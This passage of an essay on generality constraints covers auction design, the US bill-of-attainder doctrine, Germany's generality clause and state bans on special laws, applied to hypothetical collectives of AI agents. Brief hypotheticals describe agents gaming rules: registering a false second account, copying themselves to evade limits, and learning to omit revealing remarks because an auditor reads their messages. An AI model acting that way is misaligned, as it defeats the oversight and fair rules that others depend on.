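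If the seller knows only how the second-highest value is distributed, a second-price auction with a suitable minimum price guarantees at least 2 − √2, or about 58.6 percent, of the most revenue any auction could guarantee. Tang and Wang prove this by imagining identical bidders who would produce the same distribution. Let P be the most that a fixed price would earn from these bidders. A second-price auction with that price as its minimum earns at least P in every case that fits the distribution. In one such case, no auction can earn more than (1 + 1/√2)P, and dividing P by this amount gives 2 − √2. Both guarantees assume the seller's limited knowledge, so the result doesn't mean that anonymous pricing secures 58.6 percent of what Myerson's auction earns with full knowledge.

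Tang and Wang derive anonymity from the seller's ignorance, much as Rawls derived impartial principles from a veil of ignorance. For an AI collective, this suggests withholding individual bidding histories from whoever designs the auction, so that a faction can't use D's usual bids to aim a surcharge at D.

Discrimination may also stop being profitable when bidders can come and go. In *Discrimination in Procurement Auctions*, Jehiel and Lamy find that with a large pool of potential entrants and no established bidders, the best auction does not discriminate, even between groups with different characteristics. If there are established bidders, the best auction discriminates against them and in favor of entrants, however strong or weak they are. The operator of an open market for AI agents therefore has less reason to handicap strong bidders than Myerson's model suggests. A closed group of five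 agents is closer to Myerson's setting.

### Neural networks that treat bidders alike

Designers can also train a neural network to run the auction. The network takes all the bids and outputs each bidder's payment and chance of winning each item. Its training rewards revenue and penalizes *regret*, the amount a bidder could have gained by not bidding its true value. Ordinary networks can come close to the best possible revenue and still treat bidders asymmetrically, even when the best auction is symmetric.

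A *permutation-equivariant* network avoids this because its structure makes it anonymous even before training. The redistribution network that Koster and colleagues trained to win votes has the same property. Qin, He and colleagues (2022) study permutation-equivariance in auctions for several items, assuming that the distribution of values is symmetric and that a bidder's value for a set of items is the sum of its values for each one.

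The architecture guarantees that a bidder's place in the list makes no difference, but the surcharge auction meets that standard too. If A's and B's bids differed predictably in the training data, a network could learn a similar rule without anyone intending it. The architecture also doesn't ensure honest bidding, which depends on how far training has reduced regret, and a little regret may remain.

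If training removed regret completely, truthful bidding would be best whatever the other bidders did, and Azrieli and Jain's result would apply. The network could then produce only symmetric outcomes, so it could not always favor A over B when their values were equal. This holds only if the network receives nothing but bids, since other details, such as registration dates, could stand in for names.

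### Bidding for computing time and tasks

Deb and Pai's model also covers auctions in which bidders compete to do a job, with costs in place of values. In principle it applies to agents bidding for computing time or for tasks, but it assumes that bidders work out an equilibrium, which language-model agents may not do. An operator with a complete record of past bids could estimate each agent's distribution of values or costs more accurately than most human sellers could. The surcharge auction requires even less of bidders, because bidding truthfully is a best strategy even for agents that know nothing about their rivals.

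Suppose the five agents A to E hold a weekly second-price auction for an extra hour. D runs the heaviest jobs and always bids 8, while the others bid 4. The others propose that everyone whose highest rival bid is below 6 should pay 2 extra and that everyone else should receive half a unit. The proposal passes four to one. D now pays 6 instead of 4, and each of the others collects 0.5. The rule names nobody and would pass a permutation test on the agents' bids. An operator could find the target by rerunning past auctions under the proposed rule and comparing what each agent would have paid.

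D could respond by registering a second account under a false identity and bidding 6 from it, so that the highest bid against D was at least 6. D would pay 6 for the hour and receive 0.5 on each account, for a net cost of 5. Any agent could register more accounts and collect another 0.5 on each, until the operator was paying out more than it took in. A ban on paying losers would therefore protect the operator as well as D.

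Deb and Pai suggest that regulators could insist on simple auction formats, though they admit that simplicity is hard to define. An operator could avoid that problem by allowing only a short list of formats, such as a second-price auction with a fixed minimum. Someone still has to decide what to sell. In auctions of radio spectrum, companies that already own a lot of spectrum can treat small blocks of bandwidth as substitutes for one another, while new entrants need several blocks together, so the seller can favor one side by choosing the block size. The operator of an AI collective could do the same by selling computing time only in six-hour blocks, which would suit D's long jobs and be almost useless to an agent whose jobs take ten minutes.

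## The American ban on bills of attainder

A rule can single out a target without naming it, as the auction surcharge does with D. American judges have had to check for this since 1867 under the constitutional ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. The ban is much narrower than a generality constraint, because Congress may write a law about one named company as long as the law doesn't punish it. The cases all concern people and companies, so applying them to AI agents is an inference.

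### Why the Constitution forbids them

In England, a bill of attainder was originally an act of Parliament that sentenced a named person, or the members of an identifiable group, to death. The Crown usually took the condemned person's property, and the heirs lost their right to inherit. The American ban also covers bills of pains and penalties, which Parliament used to impose lesser punishments such as prison, banishment or confiscation.

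An attainder let Parliament punish someone whom a court might have acquitted. In 1641 the House of Commons put the Earl of Strafford on trial before the House of Lords. When an acquittal looked likely, his accusers abandoned the trial. Parliament instead passed an act declaring him guilty of treason, and he was executed that May.

The victims of political prosecutions had often ruined somebody else first. In a 1977 U.S. Supreme Court opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens quoted the Earl of Carnarvon's speech in the House of Lords against the impeachment of the Earl of Danby. Carnarvon recalled that Walter Raleigh had brought down the Earl of Essex, Francis Bacon had brought down Raleigh, and the Duke of Buckingham had brought down Bacon. The chain continued through Strafford and two others to Danby himself, and Carnarvon dared anyone to bring down Danby and see what followed. Politicians who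 take turns ruining one another have the same reason to accept a ban on bills of attainder as Buchanan and Congleton's alternating majorities.

Attainders were fairly common in the American states during the Revolution, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The State Bill of Attainder Clause*. States seized the property of people who had sided with the king, and Georgia banished a list of them by name. The Constitution bars both Congress and the states from passing bills of attainder. The Supreme Court treats the ban as part of the separation of powers. A legislature answers to voters, who may be angry, so independent judges and juries are better placed to decide whether a particular person deserves blame.

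### The modern test

A law is a bill of attainder if it singles out identifiable persons and punishes them without a trial. A law can meet the first requirement by naming people or by describing a group whose members are easy to identify. The third requirement is rarely disputed, because a legislature that imposes a burden by statute has held no trial. Most cases depend on whether the burden counts as punishment, which courts decide using three tests.

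| Test | Evidence that a law punishes |
|---|---|
| Historical | The burden is of a kind that legislatures once used as punishment: death, prison, banishment, confiscation, or a bar on holding certain jobs |
| Functional | Given its type and severity, the burden cannot reasonably serve any purpose except punishment |
| Motivational | The legislative record shows that lawmakers meant to punish |

The tests overlap and have no fixed weights. For example, a law's lack of a plausible nonpunitive purpose also suggests that lawmakers meant to punish, and that intent is hard to prove when the law has such a purpose. Challengers seldom win. According to *Planned Parenthood Federation of America, Inc. v. Kennedy* (2025), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, the Supreme Court has struck down laws as bills of attainder only five times, and three of those laws targeted Confederate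 sympathizers.

### Four Supreme Court cases

One of those three was Missouri's loyalty oath, which the U.S. Supreme Court considered in *Cummings v. The State of Missouri* (1867). Missouri's constitution of 1865 required clergy, lawyers, teachers and company officers to swear that they had never committed any of more than thirty disloyal acts, which ranged from fighting against the United States to expressing sympathy with the rebels. A Catholic priest named Cummings preached without taking the oath. A court fined him $500 and sent him to jail until he paid.

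Missouri argued that the oath merely set a qualification for certain professions. The Supreme Court reasoned that whether a man had once left Missouri to avoid the draft had no bearing on his fitness to teach church doctrine or administer the sacraments. It concluded that the state had demanded the oath "to reach the person, not the calling".

The Court also explained why the law was a bill of attainder despite its wording. If Missouri had declared Cummings guilty by name and barred him from preaching, that would plainly have been a bill of attainder. Declaring all priests guilty would have been one too. Letting each priest escape by swearing that he was innocent didn't change this, because the law still presumed guilt and fixed the penalty. A drafter can replace a name with a class, and then add a condition to the class, without changing what happens to the victim.

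A permutation test would not have caught the oath, because the oath applied in the same way to everyone in the listed professions. It is more useful to ask whether the criterion is relevant to the benefit at stake. Suppose five agents, A to E, adopt the rule "Only agents that have never voted against a budget may run long jobs", and only D has voted against one. The rule excludes D without naming it, and a voting record has nothing to do with the ability to run long jobs.

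*United States v. Lovett* (1946) shows that a legislature can punish through its budget. In 1943 Congress forbade the payment of salaries to three named government employees, whom a House report had called subversive and unfit for government work. Congress hadn't charged them with a crime or formally dismissed them. The provision named its targets openly, but it was part of a spending law, so the penalty looked like an ordinary decision about how to spend public money. The Supreme Court still held that the provision punished them, because its effect was to bar them from government employment.

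The law in *United States v. Brown* (1965) identified its targets by party membership. Congress had made it a crime for a member of the Communist Party, or anyone who had left it within the past five years, to serve as an officer of a labor union. The Supreme Court struck the law down, holding that party members were an easily identifiable group. It also held that taking a job away from people whom lawmakers consider tainted can be punishment even if the aim is to prevent future misconduct.

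But the Court accepted an older banking law that barred officers and employees of securities underwriters from serving as officers of banks in the Federal Reserve System. A bank officer who also works for an underwriter has a conflict of interest, whatever their character. The union law rested on Congress's judgment of a particular set of people. Among AI agents, a rule that no agent selling computing time may run the auction resembles the banking law, while a rule that no agent built on model M may run it is closer to the union law, unless somebody can show that model M runs auctions badly.

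In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), however, the Supreme Court upheld the law. After Richard Nixon resigned as president, he made an agreement with the government under which some of his White House tapes would be destroyed, including all that remained when he died. Congress responded with a law that put his papers and tapes in government custody. The law named Nixon and did not cover any other president's papers. Nixon argued that Congress should have written it to apply to a more general class.

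The Supreme Court replied that anyone who dislikes a law can argue that it should have applied to more people. A law about all presidents could be faulted for leaving out the rest of the executive branch, and a law about the executive branch for leaving out others who hold government papers. The Court held that Nixon was "a legitimate class of one" because presidential libraries already held the papers of every former president from Hoover to Johnson, and only Nixon had signed an agreement to destroy material. The law also provided compensation for any property taken, gave him access to the tapes, and let him take his objections to court.

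Stevens agreed with the result but was more suspicious of laws about one person. He thought such a narrow law rarely had a valid reason, so its narrowness would normally mark it as punishment. He made an exception because Nixon had resigned and accepted a pardon, which set him apart from all other presidents. On this view, whoever proposes a rule for one member has to identify a relevant fact that is true only of that member. A, B and C could do so if D held the group's only copy of a database, but it would not be enough that D has the lowest balance, because some agent always does.

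### TikTok: one name and a general clause

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (2024) names TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, and made it unlawful to distribute the app in the United States after January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold it. The act also lets the president apply the same restriction to other apps controlled by a foreign adversary, after public notice and a report to Congress.

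TikTok argued that the general track was a sham. The track excludes any company that operates an app mainly for posting reviews, and TikTok said this loophole was so large that the track would probably never apply to anyone. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the track a good-faith effort to deal with similar threats in future and added that Congress could have legislated about TikTok alone. The law on Nixon's papers had a similar structure, and its second part set up a commission to study the records of other officials. A general clause is easy to add to a law that names a target, so eventually applying the clause to someone else would be a better sign of good faith.

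The court accepted that the act singled out TikTok, so the attainder claim depended on whether the act also punished it. On the historical test, the court held that a forced sale isn't confiscation, and that the act resembled ordinary laws that keep companies out of certain lines of business. TikTok could also return to the market whenever ByteDance sold it. On the functional test, the court found that the act served national security by removing a risk. On the motivational test, TikTok had nothing close to the "unmistakable evidence" of an intent to punish that the court required.

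The law professor Matthew Steilen (2024) had argued in a brief that the colonies' experience with attainders supported the opposite result. The Supreme Court upheld the act in January 2025 without settling that disagreement because, as the Department of Justice (2024) described it, the question before the Court concerned only the First Amendment.

TikTok also claimed a denial of equal protection, relying on a 1988 case in which the same appeals court had struck down a targeted law. Congress had forbidden regulators to extend existing waivers of a rule against owning a newspaper and a television station in the same city. Only Rupert Murdoch's company held such waivers. The law named nobody, but the word "existing" closed the class, much as the Tuesday rule did for D. The court found that the law hit one person "with the precision of a laser beam" and that timing was the only apparent difference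 between Murdoch and other broadcasters. TikTok's claim failed because the government had identified security risks specific to it. American courts can therefore strike down a law that targets a closed class even if it does not punish, but the 1988 case involved a publisher, and courts are more demanding when a law burdens speech.

### Planned Parenthood: four criteria and no name

In July 2025 Congress cut off Medicaid money for one year to certain abortion providers. (Medicaid is the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and federal law already barred it from paying for most abortions.) The law covered an organization that met four criteria:

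- It was a nonprofit.
- It was an "essential community provider" engaged mainly in family planning and reproductive health.
- It provided abortions other than those the law exempted.
- It had received more than $800,000 from Medicaid in fiscal year 2023.

These criteria fit 37 of the 47 members of the Planned Parenthood federation and two unrelated providers, one in Maine and one in Massachusetts. Earlier bills had named Planned Parenthood. A 2017 bill instead used a description that included a threshold of $350 million in Medicaid payments during 2014, which only Planned Parenthood's members together had reached.

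In July 2025, the trial judge, Indira Talwani, blocked the law (*Memorandum & Order*). She found that Planned Parenthood's members were easily identifiable as the law's targets and would probably succeed in showing that it punished them. The law forced them to either stop providing abortions or give up their Medicaid patients. It did little to stop the funding of abortion providers in general, because it applied to almost no others. Several legislators had also said they wanted to defund Planned Parenthood.

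The First Circuit reversed the district judge in December 2025. It didn't dispute that the law would hurt the providers, that it fitted its stated purpose imperfectly, or that some legislators wanted to defund Planned Parenthood, but it held that none of this amounted to punishment. The law set a condition on future money, and providers could meet it by no longer providing abortions. The court also said that when Congress uses its power to tax and spend, judges should not find a punitive purpose unless the record compels them to. Because it found no punishment, the court didn't rule on whether the four criteria were a disguised way of naming Planned Parenthood.

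The ruling is hard to reconcile with the older cases. Lovett also concerned a spending law, and Brown treated the prevention of future conduct as punishment. The First Circuit distinguished both because they imposed lasting bars on people for their past associations or conduct. It relied instead on a 1984 decision about a law that denied federal student aid to men who had failed to register for the military draft, but let any of them become eligible by registering. Registering takes a few minutes, however, while halting abortions meant giving up part of the organization's mission. If a law is not punishment whenever its targets can escape it by changing their conduct, a legislature can single out almost any group by targeting something the group will not give up.

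It was not entirely clear whether a provider could leave the class. The text applies the first three criteria as of October 1, 2025, so a provider that changed after that date might have stayed in the class. But ABC News' *Medicaid funding resuming for Planned Parenthood after being cut off* (2026) reports that the Wisconsin affiliate stopped performing abortions for about a month, then gave up its status as an essential community provider so that it could bill Medicaid again. This change of status let it leave the class without doing what Congress wanted.

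The law also covered a provider's affiliates but did not define the term. The First Circuit read it to mean organizations under common control, not those that merely share values or professional standards. Without such a clause, a provider could avoid the law by splitting into smaller companies. Similarly, if a collective limits what each agent may hold, an agent could evade the limit by copying itself.

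The plaintiffs dropped the case on January 30, 2026, but kept the right to sue again, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Planned Parenthood Federation of America, Inc. v. Kennedy*. The First Circuit's decision therefore remains a ruling on their likely success, not a final judgment. The cutoff expired in July 2026. By then Planned Parenthood had closed nearly 30 of its roughly 600 clinics and called the cutoff a key reason. The Maine provider, which was not the intended target, had closed three primary care clinics that served about 1,000 patients, and it does not plan to reopen them.

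### Entering and leaving the class

These laws differ in whether anyone else could come under them later and whether a target could get out.

| Law | How it identifies targets | Can others enter? | Can targets leave? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri's oath | Past acts and sympathies | Yes | No | Struck down |
| Salary ban in Lovett | Three names | No | Not by their own choice | Struck down |
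| Ban on union office in Brown | Party membership | Yes | Only after five years | Struck down |
| Custody of Nixon's papers | One name | No | No | Upheld |
| TikTok act, named track | Names | No | Yes, by a sale | Upheld |
| Medicaid cutoff | Four criteria | No | Yes, at least at first | Order blocking it reversed |

Whether a law names its targets doesn't predict whether the courts will strike it down. Two of the three laws they struck down used descriptions, and two of the three that survived a challenge used names. Whether people could leave the targeted group is a better predictor. The exception is the law on Nixon's papers, which survived even though he could not leave, but that law offered to replace most of what it took from him.

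### Rules on AI developers

AI companies can expect some protection from the ban, though how much is unclear. The D.C. Circuit and the First Circuit have assumed without deciding that the ban protects corporations, while the Second Circuit has held that it does. In 2002 the Second Circuit struck down a state law that prevented the utility Consolidated Edison from charging customers for the cost of an outage at its nuclear plant. The court found evidence of an intent to punish and no wholly nonpunitive purpose.

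A bill that names an AI company can easily pass the test. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2025, would require federal agencies to remove the Chinese company's app and any successor from its owner, the investment firm High-Flyer. The bill provides for no trial, and its class is closed, since no other developer can enter it and DeepSeek cannot leave it through a sale, as TikTok could. But the government would only be declining to use a product, and the D.C. Circuit upheld a similar law against the Russian software company Kaspersky in 2018. A law that confiscated DeepSeek's American assets because of something it had already done would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

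California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, identifies the companies it covers by thresholds instead of by name. A *frontier developer* is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers have additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Only a few well-known companies met both thresholds when the law passed.

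That class is open, because any company can enter it by training a large enough model and earning enough money. Companies can also leave, because the revenue threshold applies afresh each year. The computing threshold alone would never let them out, since a company can't undo a training run. If the law referred to revenue "in 2024" instead of "in the preceding calendar year", the class would be as closed as a list of names, because a company that grew large in 2026 would escape the extra duties and the companies that were large in 2024 could never leave.

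The California law would probably pass the attainder test even if everyone knew whom it covered. It regulates future conduct, and the attorney general has to go to court to collect a penalty, so a judge decides whether a particular company broke the rules. However, the test offers little protection against a threshold that a rival has chosen for its own benefit, because the resulting duties would be a business expense rather than a punishment. For example, if one company earned $520 million and its competitor earned $480 million, the competitor might lobby for a threshold of $500 million.

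### Germany's requirement of generality

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, comes closer to a true generality constraint. Under Article 19(1), a law that restricts a basic right must apply generally and not just to a single case, whether or not it punishes anyone. The Federal Constitutional Court considers a law general if its abstract wording makes it impossible to foresee how many and which cases it will cover. This is close to Hayek's test of whether lawmakers could predict whom they would help or harm.

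The Medicaid cutoff would have been harder to defend under this rule, at least if it restricted a basic right, because Congress could have listed in advance every organization that had received more than $800,000 in 2023. California's thresholds would be easier to defend because nobody knows which companies will meet them in five years.

But the German rule also lets a legislature regulate a single case if no others of its kind exist and there are objective reasons for doing so. This exception is nearly the "legitimate class of one" from Nixon. In 2016 the court found that a law listing Germany's nuclear plants by name, with a closing date for each, did not break the rule. The list covered all the plants still running, so it singled out none of them. The rule also protects only holders of basic rights, and companies based outside the European Union generally have few. It might therefore not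 apply to a German law against DeepSeek.

### Attainder among agents

A collective that copied the American ban could still respond to a problem with one member. If D's software had a flaw that exposed everyone's passwords, the others could suspend D's access to the shared database until D passed a security check. The American test would allow the suspension because it removes a risk and ends once the risk is gone, whereas a strict ban on targeted rules would forbid it.

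The same leniency would help a faction. Suppose A, B and C vote that D gets no computing time until it stops running jobs longer than an hour, explaining that long jobs delay everyone else. The rule names D, but it concerns future budgets, has a plausible purpose and lets D end the ban by complying. A judge who followed the First Circuit would probably uphold it, even though all of D's jobs take six hours. American courts defer to legislatures most on the allocation of public money, and members of many AI collectives fight mainly over computing time. The doctrine would protect D better against expulsion, which resembles banishment, or against the seizure of its savings.

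Designers would also need their own list of punishments for the historical test, because English practice has no precedent for deleting an agent's memory or replacing its model. The motivational test might work better than it does in Congress, since an operator can read every message agents exchange before a vote. In the simulated elections described earlier, one candidate openly wrote that its tax plan would sound fair to the median voter. But agents that know an auditor reads their messages may learn to leave such remarks out.

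The most useful part of the American ban is that it separates making rules from judging violations. The group may make a rule such as "Any agent that exceeds its limit loses next week's share", but someone outside the vote decides whether D exceeded its limit. A, B and C then can't convict D just by having three votes. Rehm's voters became less willing to expel a peer when a note required evidence of a violation, but they still judged each case themselves. In the Cournot market, a separate program judged the firms under rules that neither could change.

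A separate judge needs protection, because a majority that can replace the judge, or choose which model does the judging, can get the verdicts it wants. The group must also be unable to punish conduct that was allowed at the time. Otherwise A, B and C could look up what D did last week, make it an offense in general terms, and let an honest judge find D guilty. The American Constitution bans such *ex post facto* laws in the same clauses as bills of attainder, and the Supreme Court held that Missouri's oath violated both bans.

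An independent judge and a ban on retroactive punishment do not protect D from a general rule aimed at what D will predictably do next, such as the one-hour limit on jobs. The judge will hear the evidence, apply the rule correctly, and convict D every time D does its work.

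## State bans on special laws

The federal ban on bills of attainder stops Congress from punishing people by name but not from doing them favors. Most state constitutions restrict both. Between 1851 and 1916 nearly every American state adopted a rule that laws must be general, at least where a general law is possible. These rules are the largest historical test of a generality rule. There is strong evidence that they changed the kinds of laws legislatures passed, and much weaker evidence that they reduced the power of factions.

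### A law for each favor

In the early nineteenth century, most of the laws that state legislatures passed were *special* laws, which applied to a single person, company or town. Lamoreaux and Wallis (2025), in *General Laws and the Emergence of Durable Political Parties*, estimate that they made up 70 to 90 percent of the total. A man who wanted a divorce or a new name asked his representative for an act of the legislature, and so did investors who wanted to form a corporation.

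Some favors were valuable only because few people could get them. *Democracy, Capitalism, and Equality* (Lamoreaux and Wallis 2023) describes how New York's legislature granted fewer than 10 percent of petitions for bank charters in most years of the 1830s, and gave the charters to supporters of the ruling faction. The opposition then opened banking to anyone who met fixed terms. Bank capital rose from $16 per person in 1837 to $29 in 1860.

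Legislators could pass special laws by leaving one another's bills alone, without forming a majority against a minority. Pennsylvania's House set aside one day a week for private bills, and members voted on many of them without debate. A single objection could effectively kill a bill, but members rarely objected because somebody might then object to theirs, and everyone else bore the cost. In the 1830s Indiana's leaders won support for a canal by adding expensive transport projects in other districts, and in 1841 the state defaulted on its debts. Seven other states and the Territory of Florida also defaulted in 1841 or 1842.

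### Indiana and Illinois

Indiana's 1851 constitution banned eighteen kinds of special law, including corporate charters. It also required other laws to be "general and of uniform operation throughout the state" wherever a general law could apply. Of the 30 other states then in the union, 22 eventually adopted a similar rule, as did every state admitted over the next sixty years.

Passing a general law was not enough if the legislature could still grant exceptions. In 1849 Pennsylvania let manufacturers incorporate under standard terms, but fewer than a dozen companies did so in the next five years. Many companies wanted privileges the general law did not offer, and in 1855 alone the legislature passed 196 special acts to create business corporations or amend their charters.

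Illinois adopted a general-law rule in 1870, nineteen years after Indiana. Lamoreaux and Wallis counted each state's laws by type. The table gives the number that applied only to particular people, organizations or places, out of all laws passed that year.

| Year | Indiana (rule adopted in 1851) | Illinois (rule adopted in 1870) |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 491 of 550 (89%) | – |
| 1855 | 17 of 114 (15%) | – |
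| 1861 | 34 of 154 (22%) | 429 of 536 (80%) |
| 1865 | 31 of 156 (20%) | 758 of 843 (90%) |
| 1871 | 14 of 35 (40%) | 32 of 241 (13%) |
| 1875 | 32 of 158 (20%) | 13 of 90 (14%) |
| 1885 | 42 of 159 (26%) | 17 of 131 (13%) |

Each state passed far fewer special laws after changing its constitution, while the neighboring state without a ban kept passing them. A nationwide change in the economy or in public opinion would not produce that pattern. The debt crisis alone would not produce it either, because Illinois had also defaulted in the 1840s.

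Indiana's legislature also began meeting every two years instead of every year. That might explain why it passed fewer laws, but not why a larger share of them were general. Connecticut made the same change in the 1880s without adopting a general-law rule, and its legislature more than doubled its output per session.

Pennsylvania's lawmaking changed as sharply. Charles Gibbons, a founder of the state's Republican Party, counted 81 general laws and 1,274 local or private ones in 1868. The state's general-law rule took effect in 1874. In 1879 the legislature passed 211 laws. Only a quarter were local or private, and many of those merely repealed older special laws.

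For most other states, only a cruder measure is available, the number of pages of new law each year. Among the 23 states that existed in 1851 and adopted a rule, the average number of pages fell in 20 over the following two decades. It rose in Florida, South Carolina and Maryland, where it more than doubled.

### How favors held factions together

Lamoreaux and Wallis argue that special laws sustained local factions because a politician who could deliver charters and divorces had his own followers and did not depend on the state party. In January 1868 Republicans held 54 of the 100 seats in Pennsylvania's House, but nine of them refused to support the party's favorite for speaker, and the House needed 26 ballots to elect him.

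A small faction could also withhold its votes to win an exception. That year, Republican leaders wanted stricter voter registration throughout the state. Their Philadelphia faction blocked the bill until it exempted the city and let the local bosses control the voter rolls.

Requiring laws to be general makes it harder to trade votes for special treatment. Suppose agents A and B need C's vote to cap every agent at 15 units of computing time. If the group allows exceptions, C can trade its vote for an exemption. If it doesn't, C can ask only for a higher cap for everyone, which A and B have more reason to refuse.

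Pennsylvania's ban began with Republican leaders, who in 1870 started calling for a constitutional convention to prohibit special laws. Lamoreaux and Wallis conclude that the leaders feared their party would break up. The Republican factions all seem to have expected to benefit, which fits Buchanan's idea that people accept general rules more readily when they don't know whom the rules will favor. The ban also counts against Kozinski's prediction that only a country that hardly needed such a rule would adopt it, since Pennsylvania had been passing more than a thousand special laws a year.

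Simon Cameron, a U.S. senator who led one of the two main factions, gained the most. Once legislators had fewer favors to give, government jobs mattered more, and Cameron controlled more than 200 of them at the Philadelphia customhouse and thousands in post offices. His successor, Matthew Quay, rewarded loyal legislators by sending state money for hospitals, asylums and prisons to their districts, and kept a card file of who had received what. The Democrats had relied on local favors because Republicans controlled most of the jobs, and their share of the state senate fell from nearly half to about a third.

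The ban on special laws weakened small factions and helped a large one. It covered legislation but left jobs and spending to whoever was in power. An AI collective that banned only targeted rules could have the same problem if one agent decided who got the best tasks.

General laws could also be openly oppressive. The constitution that introduced Indiana's rule barred Black people from moving to the state and denied the vote to those already there. Lamoreaux and Wallis note that the rule permitted laws that discriminated against a broad group, as long as they applied uniformly across the state.

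### Railroads and parties

Mendenhall and Hall (2025), in *Railroads and American Institutional Change*, offer a less flattering explanation of why states adopted the bans. Any legislator could introduce a divorce bill, so competition kept the price of such favors low. Legislators could profit far more from railroads and other large companies by using general regulation to favor or threaten a whole industry. But a legislator who neglected special bills would lose voters to one who didn't. Mendenhall and Hall argue that politicians solved this problem by banning special laws for everyone, much as a cartel restricts output.

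They find that doubling the length of railroad in a state or territory is associated with a 2.4-percentage-point higher likelihood of restricting special laws. This fits their theory, but railroads grew alongside cities and industry, which could have encouraged the bans in other ways. The membership of the conventions is mixed evidence for the cartel explanation. Many of Indiana's delegates came from its legislature, according to the Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Indiana General Assembly (1850-1865)*, but only one of Pennsylvania's 142 delegates was a sitting legislator.

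If Mendenhall and Hall are right, legislators kept selling favors, but to industries rather than individuals. They also point out that much of the work once done by special laws moved to government agencies, where officials could still play favorites.

There is better evidence that bans on special charters opened business to outsiders. Ohio banned them in 1851, and in the decade after the Civil War it formed 2.2 times as many corporations as New Jersey, which still allowed them. New Jersey banned them in 1875, and in the 1880s the ratio fell to 1.5. Both states were forming more corporations by then, so the fall in the ratio is more informative than New Jersey's growth alone.

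Lamoreaux and Wallis make the larger claim that general laws produced the stable two-party system. Their detailed evidence comes from Pennsylvania, and they acknowledge that nobody has studied the effect on parties in other states. They do show that one party came to dominate many states, including twelve where Republicans won more than 95 percent of statewide elections between 1894 and 1928. However, two of the twelve, New Hampshire and Vermont, never adopted a general-law rule, so a party could dominate without such a rule. States also began printing official ballots in this period and made it harder for new parties to get on them, which protected established parties whether or not a state had a general-law rule.

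### Counties with a city 27 miles away

Legislatures that could no longer pass a law for a named place could still write a description that fit only that place. In 1878 Pennsylvania ordered extra court sessions in every county that had more than 60,000 people and contained a city of more than 8,000 people that was already incorporated when the act passed and was more than 27 miles from the county seat "by the usually travelled public road". Only Crawford County, which contained the city of Titusville, qualified.

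Titusville residents went to court to make the county provide courtrooms, and they lost. In *Commonwealth ex rel. Fertig v. Patton* (1879), Justice Paxson called the act they relied on "classification run mad" and asked why the legislature had not simply written "all counties named Crawford". He objected that the act gave other counties no way to enter the class as they grew.

Four years earlier, in *Wheeler v. Philadelphia*, the same court had upheld a law that divided cities into three classes by population, although Philadelphia was the only city in the first class. The court reasoned that other cities could join that class if they grew, and that laws suited to Philadelphia might be disastrous for a small town.

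This *open-class* test is easy to apply when a law defines its class by facts that cannot change. Nebraska once set up special municipal courts for cities that had more than 13,000 people in the 1960 census and were in counties that had more than 33,000. Two of the state's 22 cities of the relevant kind qualified. Later growth could not change the 1960 figures, so in *City of Scottsbluff v. Tiemann* (1970) the state supreme court held that the class was permanently closed.

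A ban on special laws is harder to apply when another city could eventually qualify under a law, but not for a generation. The Supreme Court of Kansas (1954) considered a threshold of 120,000 people that affected only Kansas City. Topeka, the next largest city, had 82,734 people and was growing by about 1,000 a year, so it would have needed about 37 years to qualify. A legislature that wants to favor one city can set a threshold that other cities won't reach for decades.

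### Does the class fit the purpose?

Courts therefore also ask whether the classification is related to the law's purpose. In *Alexander v. City of Duluth* (1899), Minnesota's supreme court rejected a classification by population in a law about refinancing city debts, because a city's size had no natural connection with its need to refinance. The court admitted that such connections were often difficult to judge.

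Minnesota later combined these ideas in a three-part test. A class must include everyone in the same relevant situation, the distinction must be genuine, and the special treatment must meet a need that sets the class apart. According to a guide from the Minnesota House of Representatives, a class may have only one member, but courts look more closely at classes with fewer members.

Each test can catch rules that the other misses. If five agents, A to E, give extra computing time to "agents that had more than 50 completed jobs on March 1", the class is closed, even if experience is a good reason for the bonus. If they give it to "agents whose names have more than six letters", new agents can qualify, but name length has nothing to do with the need for computing time.

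Judges have not applied these tests consistently. Pennsylvania's supreme court grew stricter and in 1889 struck down a law that divided cities into seven classes. In *Opening of Ruan Street* (1890), it refused to let Philadelphia use its own procedure for valuing property taken to build roads. One judge complained that the court was now demanding uniformity, although the point of having classes was to allow different rules.

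Missouri's supreme court moved in a similar direction much later. *State Substantive and Procedural Constraints* (2017), a survey by the legal advocacy group Better Balance, reports that the court had earlier accepted statutes that in practice singled out one city. In *Jefferson County Fire Protection Districts Association v. Blunt* (2006), the court struck down a population-based law and said it would presume such a law was special if the class contained only one local government, the law left out others of similar size, and the population range was so narrow that targeting was the only apparent reason for it.

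Some courts declined to judge whether legislatures had complied with the bans. According to *Petitioners for Deannexation v. City of Goodyear* (1989), an Arizona decision, nineteenth-century courts often treated the bans as advice to legislators. Indiana's supreme court held in *Madison & Indianapolis Railroad v. Whiteneck* (1856) that judges should decide whether a general law would have been possible. In *Gentile v. State* (1868), it reversed itself and left that question to the legislature, except for subjects listed in the constitution.

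Yet special laws did not return to their old level in Indiana. Courts could still enforce the specific bans, and legislators may have come to regard special laws as improper. In Pennsylvania, Lamoreaux and Wallis read the statutes of 1875, 1879 and 1885 and found little disguised targeting apart from the classes of cities. This evasion was small compared with the thousand or more special laws the state had once passed each year.

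Pennsylvania's drafters had made enforcement easier by keeping a list of 26 subjects on which the legislature could not pass special laws. Their convention removed a broader clause that would have banned special laws wherever a general law was possible, because one delegate objected that it was vague. The drafters also barred the legislature from creating an exception by partially repealing a general law, so it could not pass a rule for everybody and then cancel it for one town.

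### Tax rules for one company

The federal government never adopted a similar ban, and the Tax Reform Act of 1986 shows what drafters can do without one. The act lowered tax rates and closed many loopholes, but it also contained *transition rules*, officially meant to protect people who had made plans under the old law. Drafters wrote many of these rules so that each fit a single taxpayer.

One rule described its beneficiary as a corporation "incorporated on June 13, 1917", with its principal place of business in Bartlesville, Oklahoma. This description identified Phillips Petroleum without naming it. The rule fails the open-class test because no new company can have a 1917 incorporation date, and it fails the test of purpose because the date has no bearing on how much tax an oil company should pay.

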